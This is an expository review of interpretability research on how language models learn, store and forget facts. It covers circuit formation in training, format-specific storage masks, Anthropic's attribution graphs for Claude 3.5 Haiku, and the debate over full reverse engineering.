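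Third, Ou and colleagues found that circuits develop from deep layers to shallow ones. They classified an attention head as a mover head if the person's name contributed at least ten times as much to the head's direct effect on the output as the words for the relation did, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. During formation, mover heads went from almost none to a stable share of the circuit, while relation heads declined. Both changes happened mainly in the middle and later layers, where the circuit also gained edges. Ou and colleagues infer that the models first learn to extract an attribute from a name, and that the lower layers then supply richer information about the person.

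The first half of this account has some direct support, though the measure could exaggerate the change. A head that copies information from names can't contribute much to the right answer until the model has learned something about the person, so some mover heads may have been in place from the start without meeting the definition. The second half is an inference, based on the edges having stabilised while performance was still improving and on Geva and colleagues' finding of enrichment in the lower layers of finished models. Ou and colleagues tracked the rank of the right answer from layer to layer at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, but did not measure what the lower layers added at the name.

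### The plateau before facts are learned

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?*, found a similar order in models trained from scratch on synthetic biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as which universities were common. Their performance then plateaued at about the level of a model that knows nothing about any individual, before they learned who had studied where. Attention-based circuits for recall formed during this plateau.

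A plausible reason for the delay is that a fact stored in the weights can't improve a prediction until some route carries it to the end of the prompt, so until then training puts little pressure on the model to store it. This would fit the test on GPT-2 Small, where no set of edges improved during formation. But the resemblance is a bit puzzling, because GPT-2 could already recall real facts before Ou and colleagues started, so it should not have needed to build a route from nothing.

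Zucchet and colleagues also found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Learning facts about the few who appear often may be enough to develop the route, which then works for everyone else. But they found that fine-tuning a trained model on new people quickly damaged what it had already learned.

### When further training rewrites a circuit

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) used real text, which is usually less tidy than invented biographies. The researchers trained three open models on 9,171 up-to-date Wikipedia articles connected with 100 people and places. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to some of them, here only in the attention layers. After every epoch, they asked the models ten questions about each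 person or place.

The models kept getting better at predicting the articles, but their answers did not keep improving. OLMo 7B scored 41% before training, 45% after two epochs and 35% after ten. Scores for individual people and places repeatedly rose above the 60% that counted as learned and then fell below it. To see whether longer training would help, Mousavi and colleagues trained LLaMA 3.2 1B for 100 epochs on only the main article for each person or place. Its score peaked at about 38% within the first five epochs and then settled between 20 and 23%.

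They looked for circuits in LLaMA 3.2 1B, again with EAP-IG. After one epoch, most of the starting circuit's edges were gone, and later circuits overlapped with it even less. They conclude that continual pre-training keeps rewriting the circuits for factual recall, and that this explains why models forget what they have just learned. This seems to conflict with Ou and colleagues, who described circuits that gradually stabilize.

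| | Ou and colleagues | Mousavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models analysed for circuits | GPT-2 Small and Medium, TinyLlama, Phi-1.5 | LLaMA 3.2 1B |
| Training text | Invented biographies | Updated Wikipedia articles |
| Facts used to find circuits | City, major and employer | Heads of state |
| Prompts per circuit | 300 | 16 |
| Edges kept | 8,000 to 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Compared with | The final circuit | The starting circuit |
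| Overlap during training | Rises | Falls |

The overlap results are compatible, because a circuit that moves steadily from one set of edges to another becomes less like the first and more like the second. When Ou and colleagues continued training their already trained GPT-2 Small on a fresh set of biographies, more than 60% of the circuit's edges changed, which resembles the drop in LLaMA. Finding out whether a circuit stabilizes or keeps changing requires comparing each checkpoint with the one before it, which neither study's overlap curve does. Some of the turnover could also come from EAP-IG, since circuit finders can return different circuits for the same behaviour.

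Performance improved until it approached a ceiling in the circuits for invented people, but it rose and fell in those for heads of state. With only 16 prompts, though, one changed answer moves the score by more than six percentage points.

The choice of prompts is another problem. Twelve of the 16 heads of state, including Emmanuel Macron and Xi Jinping, had been in office since 2022 or earlier, so the model could have learned about them in its original training. Two others, Karol Nawrocki of Poland and Catherine Connolly of Ireland, took office months after January 2025, when Mousavi and colleagues say they downloaded the articles. Unless that date is wrong, the articles can't have presented either of them as head of state. The circuit therefore mostly reflects how the model recalls old facts while it trains on new text, whereas the circuits in the biographies experiment are for facts the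 model is learning for the first time.

It is also unclear whether the rewriting causes the forgetting. With ordinary LoRA training, LLaMA 3.2 1B's average score rose from 30% to 40% by epoch 4 and was still 40% after ten epochs, even though its circuit changed and it kept gaining some people and places and losing others. In one Pythia model, every neuron in the measured agreement set had changed, but the model still handled agreement correctly. To show that rewriting causes forgetting, researchers would need to prevent the rewriting, for example by freezing the circuit's edges, and check whether the facts survive.

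### Forgetting and how to reduce it

When Ou and colleagues trained their model on the second round of biographies, it forgot less if they regularly mixed in some of the original text, a technique known as data replay. Another way to reduce forgetting is to penalise the model for departing from its earlier predictions. When Mousavi and colleagues tried this with OLMo 7B, its general skills hardly declined, but it learned very little, with its score on the questions rising only from 41% to 43%.

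Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, offer a theoretical explanation for why replay works better. They analyse a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, in which each token stores how often it occurs with each possible answer. The token "John", for instance, is associated with the majors of all the Johns in the training text. New biographies that contain "John" shift these associations towards new answers. In this simplified model, a penalty changes how quickly training reaches its end point, but not the end point itself. Replay changes the end point because the model must again predict the old facts. Their experiments with larger models agreed with these predictions, though the proofs apply only to the simplified model.

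Models also forget during their original training, when there is no sudden switch to new text. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on English Wikipedia after labelling who or what each phrase refers to, including indirect phrases such as "the team". With these labels, they could count how often a subject and an answer occurred in the same passage between any two checkpoints. They tested their one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps.

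Frequent facts were more likely to be learned, but also more likely to be forgotten. The model forgot 5.2% of the subject-answer pairs that occurred together in more than a thousand passages, and learned 8% of those that occurred together in ten or fewer. It learned most in the last 20,000 steps, even though the training updates were smallest then. Among the most frequent facts, the ones it answered correctly came more often from passages that named both the subject and the answer outright, instead of using a phrase like "the 47th president". This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest rewriting the training text to test it.

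"Forgotten" here means the model answered correctly at one checkpoint and incorrectly at the next. A borderline answer can flip this way with little change in the weights that support it. Gottesman and colleagues did not examine circuits, so their results can't distinguish the loss of a stored fact from a failure to retrieve it.

### One fact in several forms

A model's recall of a fact also depends on how the prompt is worded. Wang, Shang and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on invented biographies and then had it complete sentences with a person's attribute. With one biography per person, it got the first token of the answer right 96% of the time in sentences it had trained on but only 15% of the time in new ones. With five differently worded biographies per person, it scored about 95% on both, because it had attached the facts to the names instead of memorising sentences.

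Recognising a fact seems to be easier than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models could generally tell whether a proposed cure was correct before they could name the correct one. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure much faster than the ability to recognise it. After further training that changed the cure, they named the new one but often accepted both the old and the new as correct.

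This could mean that the model stores a fact more than once, in separate places for naming and for recognising. Or it may have a single store that holds both cures, with a stronger association for the newer one. A weak association might be enough for the model to output "yes" when asked about a cure, but not to produce the cure's name.

### Do different questions use different stores?

A database keeps one record of France's capital and uses it however someone phrases the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models work the same way. They began with 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and 230 facts, including capitals, official languages and company headquarters. They asked about each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format.

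Suppose the model first completes "The capital city of France is ___" correctly at step 90,000, and it has been able to handle open questions since step 85,000. If both formats use the same store, it should also be able to answer "What is the capital city of France?" by step 90,000. In general, a single store predicts that

$$E(f,t)\le\max\big(E(f,\bar t),\,E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

where $E(f,t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ is the first at which it does so in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the first at which it can handle format $t$ at all. "Reliably" means that the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, averages more than 0.6 over the ten wordings.

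Of 1,380 combinations of fact and format, 1,031 allowed a fair test. In 47.9% of these, the fact did not appear by the predicted checkpoint. The figure for a model with 32 billion parameters was 50.3%.

| Format | Model can handle it from | Facts that appeared in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a plain sentence | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
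| Multiple choice | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Choose the wrong answer | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | last stage of pre-training | 65.3% |

These failures are weaker evidence against a single store than they seem. Elhelo and colleagues count a model as able to handle a format once it retrieves 25% of the facts in that format. At that point, the model may still fail to retrieve up to 75% of the facts, perhaps because it is not yet good at the format. A model that has a single store but answers questions poorly would then break the prediction many times.

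Some formats may also require a stronger memory than others. Facts that the model first answered correctly in multiple choice or "choose the wrong answer" eventually appeared in other formats, excluding true or false, in only 3 to 42% of cases. For facts it first answered correctly by completing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question, the range was 40 to 90%. Elhelo and colleagues note that one would expect this if recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. The findings of Davidson and colleagues also suggest this. It can't explain every failure, because facts that the model could already produce often failed to appear in other formats.

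Elhelo and colleagues support their conclusion with a statistical test. They assume that if the model had a single store, the log-probability of a correct answer would be the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. The data clearly departed from this pattern. In the final model, effects specific to each combination of fact and format accounted for 23% of the total variance.

But a single store can also break this rule that log-probability is the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. For example, a strong and a weak fact might have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 in multiple choice, where both are near the ceiling, and 0.90 and 0.30 in sentence completion. Their log-probabilities then differ by 0.01 in the first format and 1.10 in the second. One memory strength per fact could produce this pattern, but the rule requires the two differences to be equal.

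### Separate parts for the same fact

The second half of the study looked for different storage inside four other models, from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each combination of fact and format, such as France's capital in an open question, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask: a list that marks every MLP neuron and attention head as either kept or removed. An optimisation procedure adjusted the list to minimise

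$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{nec}}+\mathcal L_{\text{suff}}+\mathcal L_{\text{spec}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{spar}}$$

- The necessity term is low when removing the marked parts brings the probability of the right answer down to chance.
- The sufficiency term is low when the marked parts can restore the answer. The researchers replaced "France" with meaningless letters, then copied in the activations of these parts from the intact prompt.
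- The specificity term is low when neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
- The sparsity term, which $\beta$ weights, keeps the number of marked parts small.

They then tested the masks on wordings and facts held back from training. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the parts for one combination of fact and format lowered the model's accuracy on it by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying the parts' activations into the damaged prompt restored 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy. Results for other models and kinds of fact were similar.

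The researchers trained the masks for each fact one after another and barred each mask from using parts that an earlier one had taken, so no two could overlap. Without this restriction, the masks still had little in common. The neurons for two formats overlapped by 5% on average, compared with 0.4% for neurons chosen at random from the same layers.

### How far masks can prove separate storage

Elhelo and colleagues argue that these results rule out a single store that the model reads in different ways. If there were such a store, removing part of it should damage the fact in every format, and removing the machinery for open questions should damage every fact in that format. Neither happened, so they conclude that the parts they found are specific to both the fact and the format.

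The argument leaves out the possibility that a model loses part of its support for an answer and still gives it. Suppose the logit of the right answer is normally 6 higher than that of the next most likely answer. Neuron A belongs to a shared store for France's capital, and removing it reduces this lead by 4 in every format. Neuron B helps the model answer open questions of any kind, and removing it reduces the lead by 4 for every fact.

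| Right answer's lead | Intact model | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|
| France, open question | 6 | −2 |
| France, multiple choice | 6 | 2 |
| Italy, open question | 6 | 2 |

Neither neuron is specific to this fact or format, and the fact has a single store. But a mask containing A and B would look specific to both, because only the open question about France goes wrong. Even the specificity term would penalise this mask only slightly, because it uses probabilities, and a lead of 2 still gives the right answer a probability of 88% against the nearest competing answer. We don't know whether real masks work like this. Reporting changes in logits as well as accuracy would help to find out, because masking a shared store should cause small losses in the other formats too.

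The search is also biased toward finding separate parts, because its specificity term penalizes including any neuron whose removal harms a fact in every format. Shared neurons could therefore contribute much to recall and still appear in none of the masks. The masks that were free to overlap have the same bias, since they were trained with the same term. In some formats, removing a mask's parts lowered accuracy by less than a third, so much of the storage could still be shared.

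Elhelo and colleagues also let the models reason in writing before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the parts for the question's format lowered accuracy on questions about landmarks by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the parts for whichever other format did the most harm lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11 to 31% with reasoning. They take this as a sign that reasoning draws on the stores for several formats, but reasoning could equally reach one store by several routes. A model that writes out "The capital of France is Paris" has turned a multiple-choice question into a sentence to complete, and can then copy the answer from its own text.

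These masks show that small sets of parts can matter much more for a fact in one format than in another. Proving separate storage would require searching for parts whose removal destroys a fact in every format but spares other facts. If that search failed where the original one succeeded, the case for separate storage would be much stronger. As a control, researchers could also train masks for two groups of wordings within one format. If these masks separated just as cleanly, the division by format would be weak evidence of separate storage, because the method could apparently split a fact along any line the researchers chose. Elhelo and colleagues propose repeating the search within a format after excluding the parts already found, since they don't know how many sets of parts can support the same answer.

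## Circuit tracing in a production model

The masks that Elhelo and colleagues trained pick out neurons and heads that a model needs for a fact, but they don't reveal what each one represents. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that replaces a model's neurons with units that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from the words of the prompt to one word of the answer.

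### Replacing neurons with features

The researchers first train a second network, called a transcoder, to produce the same outputs as the model's MLP layers when given the same inputs. Training penalises the transcoder for using many of its units at once, in the hope that each unit will respond to one concept. These units are called features because each is meant to match something that the model itself represents.

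Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right)\qquad\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP output. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely.

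Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model that, by itself, only roughly matches the original. On a test limited to tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, its best replacement chose the same next token 50% of the time. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

### From a replacement model to a graph

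Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt. They run the original model, record how strongly each attention head attended to each position, and hold those patterns fixed. They also fix the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise the residual stream. At every layer and position, they add an error node, which is the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it.

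The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 2.0 and the transcoder gives 1.7. An error node adds the missing 0.3. If someone then changes an earlier feature, the real layer might output 1.0 and the transcoder 1.2. The error node still adds 0.3, so the copy gives 1.5 instead of 1.0.

With so much held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product. If the source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, the edge to a target feature $t$ is

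$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where the weight $w_{s\to t}$ combines every route from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Take a made-up feature that promotes the word "Austin". A "Texas" feature with activation 5 and weight 0.4 contributes 2.0, a "capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5, and an error node contributes 0.5. The total input is 4.0, and if that exceeds the threshold, it is also the feature's activation.

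Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers turn each node's inputs into shares of their total size and add up the influence along every path to the output. In the example, "Texas" supplies half the input to the "Austin" feature. If that feature supplies 60% of the input to the output, and "Texas" supplies another 20% directly, the total influence of "Texas" is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.5. For a whole graph, with the shares in a matrix $A$, the influence of every node on every other is

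$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The researchers keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so people group related features by hand. In one prompt, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Because the model was forming an acronym, only the word's first letter mattered, so the three features became one group.

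The last step is to test the graph on the original model. The researchers suppress a group of features, usually by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the original values, and measure changes in later features and the answer. Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groups before measuring the effects. However, when the graph contains a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. The real test is whether the effect continues from B to later features and the output.

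### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state and then its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from Dallas to Austin, bypassing Texas.

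The interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and Haiku named the capital of another state. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely intact. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, Haiku no longer answered with a capital.

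"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives its best evidence that Haiku identifies the state before naming its capital in a swap experiment. Running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" produced features for California where the Texas features had been. In the original Dallas prompt, suppressing the Texas features and switching on the California ones made Haiku answer "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still said Dallas. The features for the state must have been able to control the output. The swap also worked with places that are not American states, though some of these features had to be switched on more strongly.

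The result is strong evidence about retrieval, including a step that tests of single facts miss, in which the model has to use one stored fact to look up another. It is weaker evidence about storage, because the weights that link Texas to Austin in the graph belong partly to the transcoder, which learned them by imitating Haiku. Haiku's own MLP weights must produce a similar effect, but the graph doesn't identify which ones.

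A feature's layer also doesn't reliably show where the model does the computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1, which makes the graph shorter and easier to read. But the layer-by-layer version also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. Hochman and colleagues found that open models usually need several layers to process a subject, and a cross-layer feature could hide this kind of repeated processing.

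The 18-layer model also uses parallel routes to recall single facts. When it completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the logits of sports in general, while features for Jordan raise the logit of basketball and lower that of football. Suppressing either route had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller effect on the other route. This fits the earlier finding by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda that separate contributions add together to favor the right answer.

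### Known and unknown names

A model that has no fact to retrieve may invent one. When Haiku continues the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball", although Batkin is not a known athlete. When a user asks in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, Haiku responds with an apology for not finding a record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's apology for not knowing an answer to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that fire in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group directly, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further, and they seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress both the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball".

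To test this, the researchers activated the known-answer features while Haiku was processing the question about Batkin. The model then named a sport, apparently at random, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features in the Jordan question sometimes made Haiku answer with words such as "Hypothetical".

The circuit suggests how some invented answers arise. Asked to name a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku's recognition of Karpathy's name seems to have activated these features. With a less familiar researcher, Josh Batson, they stayed inactive and Haiku answered that it couldn't name a paper.

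If this is right, Haiku's estimate of whether it knows a fact is at least partly separate from its memory of the fact. A model can be familiar with someone's name without having stored the detail it is asked about. But the circuit is incomplete, since activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The other interventions needed strengths well above the features' normal activations, so they could produce effects that the features don't have in ordinary use.

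### Addition without a single procedure

Haiku also adds two-digit numbers, so it can be compared with the small networks trained on modular addition. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found several routes running in parallel. One computes the last digit of the sum, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Others estimate the size of the sum, for example as about 92. The last digit and the estimates together favour 95.

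Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" left the estimate of size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

Between the inputs and the sum there are features that work like entries in a table, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". A short argument shows why some such step is necessary. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately has an input of the form $u(a)+v(b)$. For any such feature,

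$$[u(1)+v(4)]+[u(2)+v(3)]=[u(1)+v(3)]+[u(2)+v(4)]$$

If a feature adds one contribution from each number and fires when the total is positive, it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. To do so, it would have to fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the totals for those two pairs would add up to a positive number. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions and add up to the same number, so at least one of them must also be positive. The feature would therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither equals 5.

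Some of Haiku's features resemble the waves that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network, but others, such as "starts with 95", do not. So Haiku's addition looks more like a collection of partial rules, each of which narrows down the answer, than a single procedure.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these, the explanation captures only a small fraction of what the model does. They present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, without claiming to know how common those mechanisms are.

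Part of the problem is that the transcoder misses some of what the model computes. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Error nodes stand in for the missing computation, but researchers can't interpret them or trace the graph back beyond them. In a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how Haiku recognised the request as one to refuse.

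Freezing attention creates another gap, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head finds "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph shows only that Haiku predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the letter B to the position of the correct option but did not show how the model identified that option.

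Ameisen and colleagues suggested a remedy, which depends on how an attention score is calculated. The score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that is looking (the query) and one from the position it might look at (the key). If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$q^{\top}k=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}q_i^{\top}k_j$$

In the example about Aunt Sally, one important feature pair should be "this word is Aunt" in the query and "the previous word was Aunt" in the key. The number of pairs makes this analysis difficult, since 235 active features at each position could form about 55,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues developed this approach later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and added the results to attribution graphs.

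A graph is also valid for only one prompt. A different question about the same fact may activate different features, even if the mechanism is the same. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature that promoted the word covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders split these features more finely.

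The weights between features could in principle provide a description that holds for every prompt, but many strong weights have no effect because they connect features that never fire together. Filtering out these pairs helps, but it also removes cases where one feature always prevents another from firing. The circuit for unknown names depends on this kind of suppression. The researchers found it only by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, because an ordinary graph leaves out inactive features.

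Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers disturbed the 18-layer model and its corrected copy in the same way, the two changed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The difference grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more trustworthy for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

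### Why the graphs can't show how knowledge formed

An attribution graph describes a model after training. It gives no direct evidence of when the link between Texas and Austin appeared, which mechanisms replaced earlier ones, or which training text was responsible. For example, a graph of the fully trained Pythia seed 3 could not have shown that the model's agreement neurons had changed during training.

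In Haiku, features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, fire mostly in ordinary text. They feed more general "harmful request" features, which fire mostly in conversations. Lindsey and colleagues cautiously suggest that Haiku learned the separate dangers in its original training, and that fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, linked them.

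The supporting evidence is that transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. But ordinary text contains few refusals, so the transcoders may not have learned such features even if the model had them. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would be much more informative. Similarly, fine-tuning plausibly created the default to "can't answer", but the graph shows only that the default exists.

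### Tracing circuits in plain neurons

Training a transcoder also takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would need about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. Anthropic has released open tools for circuit tracing and used them on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

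Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether the transcoder is necessary. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because researchers had often measured the numbers that an MLP layer writes to the residual stream, each of which mixes the outputs of many neurons. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. When the team also switched to relevance patching, the scoring method that Yao and colleagues used in Pythia, neurons did about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that, like transcoders, break activity down into sparse features.

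About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and removing them destroyed nearly all of the behaviour. The connections were less sparse. A circuit built from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read in a diagram.

They then repeated the Dallas example in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 of these by hand, using descriptions that another system had generated, and sorted them into six groups that matched those in Haiku: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, words for capitals, and "Austin".

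The match is less striking than it sounds because the researchers already knew which groups they were looking for and had 257 neurons to choose from. Some of the labels are also loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "Austin" neuron responds mainly to words ending in "un". The interventions are better evidence. For five of the six groups, all but "state", changing the group's activations altered the model's top answer in the way the label suggested, though the researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each group.

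One neuron had a consistent effect across 50 questions about capitals. It is described as responding to the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals. Changing its activation made the model rank the state above the capital in most cases, as if it had stopped at "Texas" without going on to "Austin". So the state and its capital seem to be separate steps in Llama as well. But Arora and colleagues also freeze attention patterns when they calculate their scores, so their circuits don't explain attention any better than the transcoder graphs do.

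### Circuits for a single question

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, also work inside the original model, but their nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. They look for the edges a model needs to answer a single question, such as a hard multiple-choice question from the MMLU benchmark.

The usual measure of faithfulness breaks down on such questions. On one of them, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored −0.04, which means it gave the right option slightly less probability than the average wrong one. On a corrupted version of the question it scored −0.16. A circuit with 5,000 edges scored 0.10, so by the usual formula it "recovered" 215% of the difference. Wu and Barez replace this with

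$$\mathrm{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L_M-L_C}{L_M-L_{M'}}\right|,\,1\right)$$

where $L_M$ is the model's score, $L_C$ the circuit's and $L_{M'}$ the model's score on the corrupted question. The circuit in the example now scores 0, because it is further from the model's behaviour than the corrupted run is.

Applying EAP-IG to a single question gave poor circuits. Wu and Barez therefore had another language model write nine paraphrases of each MMLU question, found a circuit for each version, and kept whichever was most faithful on the original wording. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, these circuits scored 0.6 on average. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed about 200,000 edges to match that score.

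This shows that small circuits can come fairly close to the model's answer, but not that the model relies on them. Picking the best of ten candidates by the same score that is then reported is bound to raise that score, and some circuits may do well partly by luck. Wu and Barez looked into this using a sentence like the one about Mary and John. They compared 500-edge circuits from the original sentence and its variants, and one circuit for the whole task, and found 66 edges common to all of them. That is too many to be chance, given how many edges GPT-2 small has, but most of each circuit still depends on the wording.

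Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, so outsiders can't compare its size with that of the open models in these studies, which include GPT-2 small and, in further tests by Arora and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. This makes it hard to tell how the difficulty of tracing grows with model size.

### Is full reverse engineering worth pursuing?

Ameisen and colleagues say that the field's ultimate goal is a map of readable units and connections that holds for every input, and that their graphs fall short of it. Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for such a map.

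In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, and that nobody should expect to reduce their behaviour to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. They would rather start with high-level patterns in a model's activity and work down only as far as necessary.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a related conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. The team moved away from complete reverse engineering towards problems where it can measure whether a method helps, and it uses simple methods where they are good enough. Some of its members, including Nanda, had earlier tried in *Fact Finding* to explain how a model looks up an athlete's sport. Around the same time as the team's change of direction, Leo Gao, who works on weight-sparse models, defended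 the aim of complete reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers are still finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

The work on Haiku has evidence for both sides. Lindsey and colleagues write that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. They also warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because their method could easily miss a problem. But the California swap changed Haiku's answer as expected from the graph, and the known-name circuit suggested a specific reason why Haiku invented a paper. Lindsey and colleagues also say that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a good graph within ten minutes.

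Whether a person can understand how a model stores knowledge depends a lot on what counts as a full explanation. A complete description of a model that has memorised millions of unrelated facts can't be much shorter than a list of those facts. If an explanation has to include every fact, Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that no person could follow it. But someone can understand how a dictionary works without reading every definition. Similarly, a useful explanation of a model's memory could describe how it recognises a subject, finds the stored information and selects an answer, and treat the individual facts as data.

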